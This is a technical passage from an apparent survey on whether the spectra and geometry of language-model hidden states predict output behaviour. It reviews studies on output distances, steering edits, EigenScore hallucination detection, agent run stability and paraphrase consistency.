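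Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared ten models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. For each model, he measured how far apart its next-token probabilities were for every pair of texts, using the Fisher–Rao distance

$$d(p, q) = 2\arccos \sum_a \sqrt{p_a q_a},$$

which depends only on the probabilities and ignores the model's internal coordinates. He then checked whether two models ranked the pairs of texts in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for these output distances, 0.62 for distances between hidden states in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last layer.

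The outputs therefore agree more closely than the hidden states, but the hidden states' agreement of 0.62 is still far from arbitrary. When Picozzi applied random stretches that left behaviour unchanged, agreement between hidden states steadily declined while agreement between outputs stayed constant. The original agreement between hidden states must come from training, since models can produce the same outputs without it. This evidence concerns distances between texts rather than singular values, but it supports the reply that trained models occupy only a small part of the space of possible reparameterisations.

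A correlation between spectrum and consistency could thus hold in the models tested but break under a different architecture or training method. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* makes the related point that a measure can describe a model's input–output function only if it stays the same under every change of coordinates that preserves that function. Singular values stay the same under rotations, but not when stretches are also allowed.

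### Variance and sensitivity

A separate difficulty remains even when the coordinates are fixed. The directions in which hidden states vary most may have little effect on the output. Picozzi writes the KL divergence caused by a small change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ in a hidden state as

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\mathbf{G}\,\boldsymbol{\delta},$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction at that point. In 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the measured divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted value, with a median ratio of 1.00.

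The formula shows how the spectrum enters. If hidden states vary slightly around their mean, with covariance eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ along directions $\mathbf{v}_i$, the average divergence from the prediction at the mean is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i g_i, \qquad g_i = \mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{v}_i.$$

Suppose the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are 100 and 1 and the sensitivities $g_i$ are 0.001 and 1. The leading direction holds 99% of the variance but contributes only 0.05 to the divergence, while the other contributes 0.5. A spectral measure is computed from the $\lambda_i$ without the $g_i$. The approximation fails for large differences, such as those between unrelated prompts, but sensitivity still matters there.

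*Capacity without Access* reports that hidden states in the middle layers of language models have a spectrally diverse covariance but project only weakly onto the subspace relevant to the output. Adding a small pathway from these layers to the final readout changed the models' behaviour in ways that suggested the layers hold useful features to which the output has little access. Because the pathway changed that access, the experiment does not show that a broad spectrum improves behaviour.

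The same hidden states can also give different predictions when only the readout changes. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that, during Pythia-6.9B's training, a linear classifier could identify from the hidden states whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's own readout expressed the distinction. The classifier could use any direction, whereas the model's choice depended on the difference between two fixed rows of its readout matrix.

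The paper also applies a later readout to earlier hidden states of the smaller Pythia-1B. For hidden states from training step 256, replacing that step's readout with the one from step 1,000 lowered the average loss on Wikipedia text in nine languages by 1.50 nats. For states from step 512, the loss fell by 0.15 nats. Changing the readout left the hidden states, and therefore their spectra, unchanged.

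*Beyond the Readout* (2026) separates the two kinds of direction exactly in a 22-dimensional subspace that carries numerical values from 0 to 99. Nine dimensions account for all of the subspace's direct effect on the scores of the digit tokens. The other 13 have no direct effect on those scores but still hold the numbers in an orderly arrangement. Later layers could use that arrangement, so these 13 dimensions may still affect the output, but a spectrum over all 22 would mix them with the other nine.

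### Why large changes in token scores are not enough

*Beyond Scalars* proposes weighting directions by their effect on the token scores, but this counts every token equally, however improbable it is. If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half, raising one score by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and lowering the other by $\varepsilon$ produces a divergence of about $\varepsilon^2/2$. Making the same change to the scores of two very improbable tokens produces almost no divergence.

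Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested how much the directions that the unembedding amplifies least affect predictions in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. The unembedding is the readout matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$, here combined with the final normalisation gains. Xu replaced each hidden state's component in the 5% least amplified directions with its average over other documents. This moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. The weakly amplified directions carry a large share of the difference between the two most probable tokens.

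The effect varied across documents. It exceeded that of random changes in only 47–68% of them, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. Xu ranked directions by the singular values of the unembedding rather than those of a hidden-state matrix. When he tested the directions in which the hidden states vary most, their excess effect per unit of change in the scores was far smaller. So neither variance nor the size of the change in scores reliably indicates what matters for prediction.

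### Concepts outside the high-variance directions

Some evidence suggests information about meaning lies mostly outside the leading directions of the unembedding matrix. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) studied 27 word-level contrasts, such as male and female or present and past tense. For each contrast, they averaged the differences between the final-layer hidden states of paired words. They then measured where the resulting direction lay among the eigenvectors of the unembedding covariance, ordered from high variance to low.

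On average across 17 models, the leading eigenvectors that captured half the energy of a random direction held 76% of the variance, while those that captured half the energy of a concept direction held 93%. Concept directions therefore lay more in low-variance eigenvectors than random directions did, which the researchers call spectral anti-concentration. Subtracting the representations of paired words could produce this effect artificially by removing what the words share, so they repeated the test with features from sparse autoencoders and with linear classifiers, and found the same tendency.

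The finding is less general than they suggest. They report anti-concentration in all 17 models, but their score compares a direction with a straight line, and random directions also score negative. Compared with random directions, the shift is absent or reversed in three models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and OLMoE). In Qwen2.5 3B, the classifiers' directions scored −0.185 on average, hardly different from −0.175 for random ones.

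"High-variance" here also refers to variance across the rows of the unembedding matrix. The hidden states may vary most along other directions, and Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance of activations could show a different structure. Their result shows that a large eigenvalue in the unembedding matrix is no sign that a direction carries much meaning, but it does not prove that a hidden-state spectrum misses concepts.

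In six of eight models, classifiers identified parts of speech better from the top 10% of directions than from the bottom 10%, though by at most 5.2 percentage points. Classifiers that used all directions did much better than either, so grammatical information is spread across many directions.

Acharya and colleagues tested whether these differences affect generation. They split each concept vector into components along the top 10%, the middle and the bottom 10% of the eigenvectors, and added one component at a time to the hidden states in four layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top component raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 383%, while the bottom one raised it by 223%. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same asymmetry at some strengths of the added component, but Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B did not. The researchers chose which strengths to report after seeing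 the full range of results. They varied the direction of the added vector, so the asymmetry is not evidence that concentration itself changes the output.

They also tried using the covariance to transfer concept directions from one language to another. The method beat a simple rotation in 50.3% of cases with the real eigenvectors and in 51.0% with random eigenvectors and the same eigenvalues. Neither version clearly improved on the rotation, and this matched-spectrum control gives no evidence that the particular directions helped.

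### How much hidden geometry behaviour reveals

The case for a link between geometry and behaviour is stronger when researchers ask a model to compare many items. In *From Associations to Activations*, eight models answered association questions about 5,000 nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model saw a cue word and 16 candidates and chose the two most closely related to the cue. It did this 313 times per cue with different candidates, which covered all the nouns. In the free-association task, the model named five words associated with the cue and repeated this 126 times per cue.

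The researchers built a response profile for each cue and calculated the similarity between each pair of profiles. They then correlated these similarities with the cosine similarities of the corresponding hidden states. The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. Two older sources of word vectors, FastText and BERT, reached 0.20 and 0.11. We can therefore learn a good deal about the relations between a model's hidden states from its choices among fixed options, although a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variance.

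Much of what can be recovered is common to many models. The average hidden-state similarity in the other seven models correlated at 0.74 with that in the model under test. A regression predicted the tested model's hidden-state similarity from this average and the older word vectors. Adding the model's own forced-choice similarity raised the explained variance on held-out words by 2.2 percentage points on average, and by 15.9 points in one condition for Gemma 2 9B.

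The result supports the view that training ties hidden geometry to behaviour, because an arbitrary stretch could change the hidden similarities without changing any of the choices. But it does not recover a spectrum, because halving every similarity between different words would make the cloud less concentrated and still leave the correlation at 1. The largest eigenvalue of the similarity matrix would fall from $1+\mu$ to $1+\mu/2$, where $\mu$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with its diagonal set to zero. The study is also correlational and does not measure whether the models give the same answer when asked again.

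### Editing the singular values before a sink forms

Yang and Song come closest to testing the spectrum directly. Besides predicting when attention sinks form, they edited the hidden states before that point. They centred the hidden-state matrix, decomposed it and changed only its 32 largest singular values:

$$\ln \sigma_i' = \ln \sigma_i + \eta\, d_i.$$

Here $d$ is a pattern of changes learned from other prompts and $\eta$ sets its strength. In Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, the pattern came from comparing states shortly before a sink with states further away. The edit preserved the average hidden state, the singular directions and the total centred energy. It was applied after the current layer had computed its attention, so it could affect only later layers.

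The researchers applied the pattern in both directions and compared the effects on later sinks. Moving the spectrum towards the state that normally precedes a sink weakened sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1. GPT-OSS, whose pattern came from prompts with strong and weak later sinks, showed the expected effect. Editing towards the strong-sink pattern strengthened the sink in all 30 test prompts. The average difference was 0.056, just outside the range of −0.055 to 0.055 that covered 95% of random spectral edits of equal size.

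These edits to the singular values changed attention inside the model. The learned pattern had an unusual effect compared with the random controls. But the controls were also spectral edits, so the comparison does not show whether spectral edits matter more than other changes of the same size. In GPT-OSS, the learned edit changed next-token probabilities by an average KL divergence of 0.011, comparable to the random edits. Yang and Song did not test whether the edit made answers more consistent.

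A further measurement suggests that the spectrum alone does not determine even the effect on attention, which also depends on the direction in which the hidden states move. Making the GPT-OSS edit one or two layers earlier preserved about 100% and 96% of the intended spectral change at layer 10, respectively. The perturbation there was at least as large as in the direct edit but pointed in a different direction, with cosines of 0.81 and 0.65 to the direct one. Its effect on attention in the next layer almost vanished or changed sign.

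### Carrying one prompt's geometry to another

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, looked for the simplest transformation that makes a model given prompt A respond as it would to prompt B. For example, prompt A asks about a story's topic and prompt B about its emotion. They recorded the last token's hidden state for many stories under both prompts, then fitted maps from the A states to the B states. They tested each map on new stories by running the model with prompt A, replacing one hidden state in one layer with its mapped version, and letting the model continue.

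Adding the same vector to every state moved the answers substantially towards those for prompt B. The addition shifts the cloud of states without changing its centred singular values. Also rotating the cloud and scaling it uniformly improved the answers further, and neither rotation nor uniform scaling affects the ratios, shares or counts. The model therefore began to perform a different task while the normalised centred spectrum remained that of prompt A.

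More flexible maps did better. The next map scaled each axis separately, which can change the spectrum, and modestly improved the geometry. Affine maps, which can also mix coordinates, were the first to nearly recover the arrangement of stories under prompt B, and they further improved behaviour. But they also placed each hidden state closer to its target. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of the change in spectrum, though a matched-spectrum control could help.

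The researchers tested six models, three of which also process images. They scored answers by keyword, checking whether each addressed the right attribute and was correct. They did not sample repeated answers, so the study concerns which task a model performs rather than how consistently it does so.

### A conceptor with a matched control

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, isolated a component of an intervention that depends explicitly on the covariance spectrum. A conceptor is a soft filter built from the covariance of hidden states that express a trait, such as sycophancy. For a covariance eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, its coefficient is

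$$c_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha^{-2}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the filter's strength. The complement of the filter multiplies each deviation from the trait's average state by $1 - c_i$ and so shrinks the high-variance directions most. The intervention then multiplies everything by a gain $\beta$, which was 2 in the main experiment.

The whole operation enlarged all of the trait's directions, although it was meant to suppress them. The largest coefficient in any fitted filter was 0.17, so even the most strongly filtered direction grew by a factor of 2 × 0.83, or 1.66. Comparing the intervention with an unmodified model would therefore mix the effect of the filter with that of the gain, so the researchers used a control with the same centre and gain but no filter. Because the control enlarges all directions equally, the two versions differ only in how much the filter flattens the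 spectrum.

They compared 480 pairs of responses from three models on four traits, using the same questions and random seeds. The texts differed in 285 pairs, but the filter had no clear average effect on how strongly the responses expressed the trait, which another language model rated from 0 to 100. The average differences ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 across the twelve combinations of model and trait. Every 95% interval included zero, though some were wide enough to allow a meaningful effect.

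The filter must have caused the differences between the texts, since nothing else varied. It is unclear whether the filter's relation to the spectrum mattered, because no condition used a random matrix of equal size. A tiny change in the probabilities can alter one sampled token and therefore the rest of an answer. The filter's contribution was also small, 0.1–7.8% of the displacement the control produced. Stronger settings raised this to as much as 130%, but the researchers did not generate responses with them.

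Newly trained linear classifiers recognised the trait from hidden states with 89.3% balanced accuracy both before and after the conceptor edit, because the edit is invertible and new weights can compensate for it. Removing a single direction chosen by LEACE, a method for erasing linearly readable information, reduced accuracy to 66.3%. Removing 20 random directions left it at 89.1%.

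## Agreement among repeated answers to one prompt

When each row of a hidden-state matrix comes from a different answer to the same prompt, the spectrum shows how much the answers differ. Chen and colleagues introduced EigenScore, which uses such a matrix to detect hallucinations (fluent but false answers).

### How EigenScore works

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Sample $K$ answers to the prompt.
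2. Take one hidden-state vector from each answer.
3. Centre the vectors and compute their $K \times K$ covariance matrix, which records how similar each pair of answers is.
4. Add a small constant $\alpha$ to the diagonal, which raises every eigenvalue by $\alpha$.
5. Average the logarithms of the resulting eigenvalues.

If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues before step 4, the score is

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log_{10}(\lambda_i + \alpha).$$

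A higher score means more varied answers. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its printed eigenvalues and scores match base 10.

Take three answers and $\alpha = 0.001$, and centre the vectors by subtracting the average answer. If the answers are identical, all three eigenvalues are zero before the constant is added and 0.001 afterwards. Each logarithm is −3, so the score is −3, the lowest possible. If the answers differ and the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1 and 0, the score is

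$$\frac{\log_{10} 1.001 + \log_{10} 0.101 + \log_{10} 0.001}{3} \approx \frac{0 - 0.996 - 3}{3} \approx -1.33.$$

The third eigenvalue has to be zero, because three centred points always lie in a plane through the origin.

Chen and colleagues' own centring keeps what the answers share, so ten identical answers score slightly higher. In the published examples, one eigenvalue is about 5.2 and the other nine are at the floor of 0.001, so the score is (0.72 − 27)/10, or −2.63.

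If the three answers in the example move ten times closer together, the eigenvalues become 0.01, 0.001 and 0. The top share stays at 0.91, but the score falls from −1.33 to −2.55. EigenScore therefore depends on both how far apart the answers are and how many directions they differ in.

The measure responds to wording as well as meaning. The same answer after the same prompt always produces the same hidden state, so an exact repeat adds an eigenvalue at the floor. In nearly all of the examples that Chen and colleagues print, the number of eigenvalues above the floor equals the number of different strings among the ten answers. When they asked LLaMA-7B where the body best absorbs iron, the ten answers included "small intestine", "the small intestine" and "in the small intestine". There were seven different strings and seven eigenvalues above the floor.

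A trivial difference in wording can affect the score nearly as much as a real disagreement. The score was −2.40 when some answers to an economics question were "substitute" and the others "a substitute", and −2.38 when one answer to a music question named Clare Torry and the rest named Freddie Mercury.

### The original results

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested whether EigenScore could separate wrong answers from right ones in LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B. They compared it with lexical similarity, which measures the overlap in wording between pairs of sampled answers, and with perplexity, which here uses only the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. The AUROC values for LLaMA-7B were as follows:

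| Question set | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.641 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.815 | 0.749 | 0.575 |
| Natural Questions (no passage) | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.740 |
| TriviaQA (no passage) | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.836 |

The most relevant comparison is with lexical similarity, because it also measures agreement among sampled answers. EigenScore's advantage over it was largest on SQuAD and almost disappeared on TriviaQA, where answers are usually one or two words long. Answers this short may rarely express the same meaning in different words, so comparing hidden states would add little to comparing the words themselves.

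Part of EigenScore's advantage in the table comes from feature clipping, a second technique that was used with EigenScore but not with lexical similarity. Clipping limits extreme values in the second-to-last layer while the model generates its answers. When both measures used clipping, the gap on CoQA shrank from 5.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

Hidden states from the middle layers worked much better than those from the first or last layers, and the last token's hidden state worked better than the average over all tokens. Performance improved as the number of sampled answers increased to about 15, then levelled off. Performance dropped sharply at temperatures above 1.

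### A broader test in 2026

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors on newer models and 17 datasets covering summarisation, mathematics, code and tool use as well as question answering. EigenScore did worse than in the original tests. In each of the three models below, its average AUROC was no higher than lexical similarity's and well below those of SAPLMA and MIND, two classifiers trained on hidden states.

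| Detector | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| MIND | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The two classifiers had an advantage because they learned from labelled answers to the same datasets, whereas EigenScore needs no labels. EigenScore was close to chance on summarisation, at 0.50 to 0.54 across four models, but on code generation it reached 0.72 in Llama 3.1 8B, the highest value of any detector for that model.

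The benchmark used different settings from Chen and colleagues. It averaged the last-layer hidden states of all the answer's tokens, and it sampled only five answers, at temperature 1. EigenScore had performed worse with the last layer, averaging and small samples in the original experiments, so the benchmark probably underestimates how well it can perform. But lexical similarity used the same five answers, so the small sample alone cannot explain why EigenScore lost its lead.

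Even the near-chance results may overstate how well the detectors work. No detector had an AUROC below 0.5 in any task category, although an uninformative detector should fall below 0.5 about half the time. This could happen if the direction of each score in the benchmark was chosen after checking which answers were wrong, which would turn an AUROC of 0.45 into 0.55.

### Measuring disagreement without predicting it

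EigenScore can only be calculated after the model has generated several answers, when one could also compare the texts directly. The score is therefore more a measure of disagreement than a prediction of it. It can still be useful because it is fast. Chen and colleagues report that the spectral calculation and clipping together add only 0.06 seconds per question, whereas methods that use another large model to compare the answers take about ten times as long overall.

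One could compute EigenScore from five answers and test whether it predicts agreement among five new ones better than the texts of the first five do. The original tests and the benchmark's AUROC comparisons don't address this, because they measure how well the score predicts whether answers are correct.

Measuring agreement does not detect an error that the model repeats in every answer. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B which team had won the most Stanley Cups, the sampled answers all named the Detroit Red Wings instead of the Montreal Canadiens. These answers scored −2.63, the same as the answers to a question about the Holy Roman Empire that the model got right every time. Only scores above −1.74 were classed as hallucinations, so neither set was flagged.

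Feature clipping was meant to expose such errors by making the model less certain. It helped in some cases, but two of the three published examples are weak evidence for it. When asked for the top wine-producing states, the model answered "California" every time without clipping. With clipping, some answers named other states and the score rose above the threshold. When asked who the player is in *Assassin's Creed 4*, the model answered "Edward Kenway" every time without clipping and gave a mixture of names with it. The paper counts both as detected hallucinations because the dataset lists "Washington" and "third-person perspective" as the correct answers. But California is the largest wine producer in the United States and Kenway is the game's main character, so clipping made the model less consistent about reasonable answers. In the third example, the question about Freddie Mercury, the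 score rose only to −2.38 and the error went undetected.

Reasoning before answering may make repeated errors harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that models became more certain of their final answers, including wrong ones, when prompted to reason step by step. On a set of science questions, step-by-step prompting raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%, but the AUROC of its answer probabilities fell from 0.86 to 0.77. Detectors based on agreement between samples were less affected than those based on internal states, possibly because separate samples can follow different lines of reasoning even if the model is certain at the end of each.

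### Comparing an agent's runs before they finish

Hidden states can be more informative about future behaviour if researchers record them partway through a task. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, recorded them in an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B that searched for documents to answer questions. At each step, the agent wrote a thought, chose an action such as a search, and received the result. They used 50 easy comparison questions with yes-or-no answers and 50 hard questions that required at least two retrieval steps. They ran each question ten times at temperature 0.5 and obtained 988 usable runs.

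They recorded the hidden state of the last token the agent wrote in each step. For each question, they calculated the average cosine similarity between all pairs of runs at the same step. This average is not a spectral measure. A high average cosine implies a high uncentred top share for vectors of unit length, but it does not measure how the remaining differences are distributed after centring.

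The main measure of behaviour was variation in trajectory length, calculated as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean. When the runs on a question had more similar hidden states at step 4, their lengths tended to vary less. In layer 40 of 80, the correlation across 94 questions was −0.348 (95% interval −0.51 to −0.16), so similarity accounted for about 12% of the variation between questions. Runs with more similar hidden states also tended to have fewer distinct action sequences.

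The researchers found this result by scanning 55 combinations of step and layer, but it remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The negative correlation was absent in the first two steps, appeared in the third and was strongest in the fourth. By then, the agent had already chosen several actions and read their results, so the measure predicts later behaviour partly from differences that have already emerged.

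#### Shared evidence

Two runs that retrieve the same documents will probably have similar hidden states and continue in similar ways. Mehta and Datta tested this by comparing the retrieved texts using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. The similarity of these texts correlated with variation in length at −0.63, much more strongly than the similarity of the hidden states did.

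| What the researchers controlled for | Correlation of hidden-state similarity with variation in length |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.35 |
| Question difficulty and accuracy | −0.45 |
| Which documents the runs retrieved | −0.31 |
| Similarity of the full retrieved texts | 0.09, not significant |

Controlling for difficulty and accuracy made the association stronger, so it does not arise merely because easy and hard questions differ in both similarity and stability. But controlling for the full text of the evidence left no clear association. In ordinary runs, the hidden states may therefore add little to what one can learn by comparing the documents the agent has read.

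The researchers also tried to change the agent's behaviour while keeping the earlier context fixed. At step 3, they told it to commit to a reasoning strategy, and compared this with adding a neutral text of the same length. The average variation in trajectory length was 0.095 with the instruction, 28% lower than the 0.132 with the neutral text. With no added text it was 0.112, so part of the difference arose because the neutral text made the agent less consistent. The instruction's advantage over no added text was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and accuracy did not improve.

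#### Correctness and agreement on the answer

Hidden-state similarity did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 for questions where it usually gave the same wrong answer, and the difference was not significant. Runs in the second group varied about twice as much in length, even though their hidden states were at least as similar. An agent's answers, path and hidden states can therefore differ in how stable they are.

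Similarity did not predict whether runs would agree on the final answer either (a correlation of −0.13, p = 0.22). The main result concerns how long the agent takes to reach an answer, and it came entirely from the easy questions, where the correlation was −0.57, compared with −0.02 for the hard ones.

#### Replication

Two other models also showed the association between similar hidden states and stable trajectory length on the same questions. At step 4, the strongest correlation was −0.65 in Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.36 in Phi-3 Medium (14 billion parameters). Llama 3.1 70B also showed the association on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several implicit reasoning steps. The correlation there reached −0.83 at step 3, across 50 questions.

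Mehta and Datta fixed the expected direction of the correlation before these replications, which makes a chance finding less likely. But they chose the reported step and layer separately for each model and task, so the largest values probably overstate the effect. At step 4 on the original questions, the correlation was strongest at layer 8 of 80 in Llama (−0.40) but at layer 64 of 80 in Qwen. Choosing the layer for a new model would therefore require separate data. The correlations could also reflect shared evidence, as in the original experiment, so we cannot conclude from their size alone that the hidden states contain additional information about stability.

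A classifier based on hidden-state similarity could identify the more variable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, using only three partial runs per question. This could help decide which questions need more runs or human review, but not which answers to trust.

### Close together but spread over many directions

Average similarity and effective dimensionality can rank the same answers in opposite orders. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found an example when they re-examined a claim by Jiang and colleagues (2025) that different language models produce very similar creative writing. Jiang and colleagues' main example was the prompt to write a metaphor involving time. They reported that responses from 25 models formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

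For the new analysis, 15 models each wrote 50 metaphors about each of 12 topics, including time, love and food. The researchers used a separate model to turn each response into an embedding, a vector that represents the text. Because these embeddings come from the outputs rather than the hidden states of the models that wrote them, they can be used to compare models with different internal coordinates, but they don't directly measure how each model represents the prompt.

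One of their measures, Rao's quadratic entropy, is the average distance between pairs of responses. If the $n$ embeddings $\mathbf{x}_i$ have unit length and average $\mathbf{m}$, and distance is one minus the cosine, then

$$Q = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j = 1 - \|\mathbf{m}\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the centred covariance matrix. The average distance is therefore the total variance. Effective rank and the participation ratio divide by that total, so they describe only how the variance is distributed.

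Time was the least diverse of the 12 topics by average distance between responses from the same model, but one of the two most diverse by effective rank and the participation ratio. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, so their embeddings were close together, but the small differences between them pointed in many directions.

Responses that repeat the same idea in slightly different words can have a high effective dimensionality. Suppose the responses on one topic vary equally in 20 directions, with an eigenvalue of 0.01 in each, and those on another topic have eigenvalues of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first set is more tightly grouped, since its average distance is 0.2 and the second set's is 0.6. But the first set's participation ratio is 20, compared with 2.6 for the second.

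Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to label the comparison in each metaphor from its text alone. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses about time, and a weaver in 13.6%. The rest were varied, so there was one dominant idea rather than two clusters. They applied the entropy formula behind effective rank to these labels and obtained an effective number of 6.2 comparisons. For the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.9. Much of the apparent variety therefore came from responses that offered several metaphors to choose from.

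When all 12 topics were labelled in a similar way, the topic of time had the second least diverse ideas. In this case, average distance matched the content better than the number of directions did. This result comes from one topic in a creative task, but it shows why a low effective rank should not by itself define agreement. Two sets of answers can have the same effective rank even if one contains minor rewordings and the other conflicting claims.

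Average similarity can be high even when answers express different ideas, because answers to the same prompt share a subject and often a format. Jiang and colleagues compared such answers with responses to unrelated prompts, whose median cosine similarity was about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used for convergence. Pairs in the original data exceeded it two to three times as often, so some similarity remained beyond this baseline. Hidden states from repeated runs also share a prompt, so a cosine of 0.90 between them is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the states are when the runs go on to disagree.

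## Rewording the question and changing the examples

Agreement among repeated samples measures how stable an answer is for one wording of a question. People rarely repeat a question word for word, so it also matters whether the answer stays the same when the input changes in a way that should make no difference. Such a change alters the prompt's hidden states, so researchers can measure how far they move before the model generates anything. If the structure of hidden states reflects consistent behaviour, it should help predict which prompts will get the same answer after the change.

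### Paraphrases of simple facts

An early test found almost no connection. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are masked language models that fill in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. The researchers compiled 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and the network that first showed it. The models chose each completion from a list of possible answers, and a consistent model would choose the same network for "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on".

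The consistency score is the share of pattern pairs that get the same completion. If three of five patterns give one answer and two give another, four of the ten pairs agree and the score is 40%. On the 31 relations with a single correct answer per subject, the best model averaged 61.1%. BERT-large's score ranged from 44% for owners to 92% for capital cities. Models tended to be more consistent on relations where they were more accurate, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.82.

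Elazar and colleagues took the last-layer hidden state at the missing word and grouped these states with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a set number of centres. They then compared the clusters with the subjects and with the sentence patterns using V-measure, which is 1 when clusters match a set of labels exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated. The clusters mostly followed the wording. If the hidden states mainly represented facts, every sentence about *Homeland* would have fallen into one cluster.

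The rank correlation between V-measure and consistency was close to zero in every model except one version of BERT-large, where it was 0.395 (p < 0.05). The researchers tested seven models, so the chance of at least one significant result without any real effect would be about 30% if the tests were independent. If each relation supplied one data point, only correlations beyond about ±0.36 would be significant, so the study could also have missed a weaker one.

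V-measure depends on which hidden state belongs to which subject, so it is not a spectral measure. For example, two subjects and two wordings could give the four hidden states (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1), which form a matrix with singular values 8 and 2. If the first coordinate depends on the wording and the second on the subject, grouping the states into two clusters separates the wordings, and the V-measure for subjects is 0. If the coordinates swap roles, the V-measure is 1. The singular values are the same in both cases, so the 2021 result does not show whether a spectral measure would do better.

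A model's answers can agree even when its hidden states are not close together. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large was highly consistent about capital cities, yet in a plot of its hidden states for that relation, most were grouped by wording. They concluded that only part of the representation explains the model's behaviour. This fits the later evidence that the directions in which hidden states vary most may have little effect on the output.

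They also trained BERT-base to give similar predictions for paraphrases, which raised its consistency on new relations from 58.2% to 64.0%. When they left out the usual word-prediction objective, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

### Irrelevant details in physics problems

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) tested more recent models on 155 families of physics problems. Each family has four versions that differ in one detail that doesn't affect the answer. In one family, the model has to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Other families mention a second, unconnected system with a value in the same units as the answer, or state one quantity in different units. A computer algebra system checked that the correct answer is the same in all four versions.

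The researchers did not measure whether the model's answer changed. They fed it the correct answer $y^*$ and recorded the probability it assigned to that text after each version $x_j$. The sensitivity of a family is the largest drop from the first version, $x_0$:

$$S = \max_{j}\left[\ln p(y^* \mid x_0) - \ln p(y^* \mid x_j)\right].$$

A family counted as sensitive if $S$ was at least 0.5, meaning the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen2.5 7B was sensitive on 70 of the 140 families and Llama 3.1 8B on 32. Both models were sensitive on 25 families. In the kinetic energy problem, Qwen answered 36 J every time, but the probability of that answer fell by a factor of 2.8.

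A model can therefore give the same answer to every version of a question and still count as sensitive. In one family of questions, the correct answer is a torque of 6.928 N·m. Llama answered 8 N·m to all four versions, but the label is "sensitive" because the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of 7. Qwen gave three different answers to the same prompts, but it never assigned the correct one a probability above about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. In such cases the label depends on the probability of an answer that the model would practically never write.

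Mishra and colleagues predicted the label with a probe, a classifier trained on hidden states. They averaged the hidden state of the prompt's last token over the four versions. They then trained a logistic regression on all but one family and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each of 135 families and for every layer. The probe did best at layer 18 of 28.

| Predictor of sensitivity in Qwen2.5 7B | AUROC |
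|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict correct answers | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Classifier using the entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Classifier using the words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.537 |

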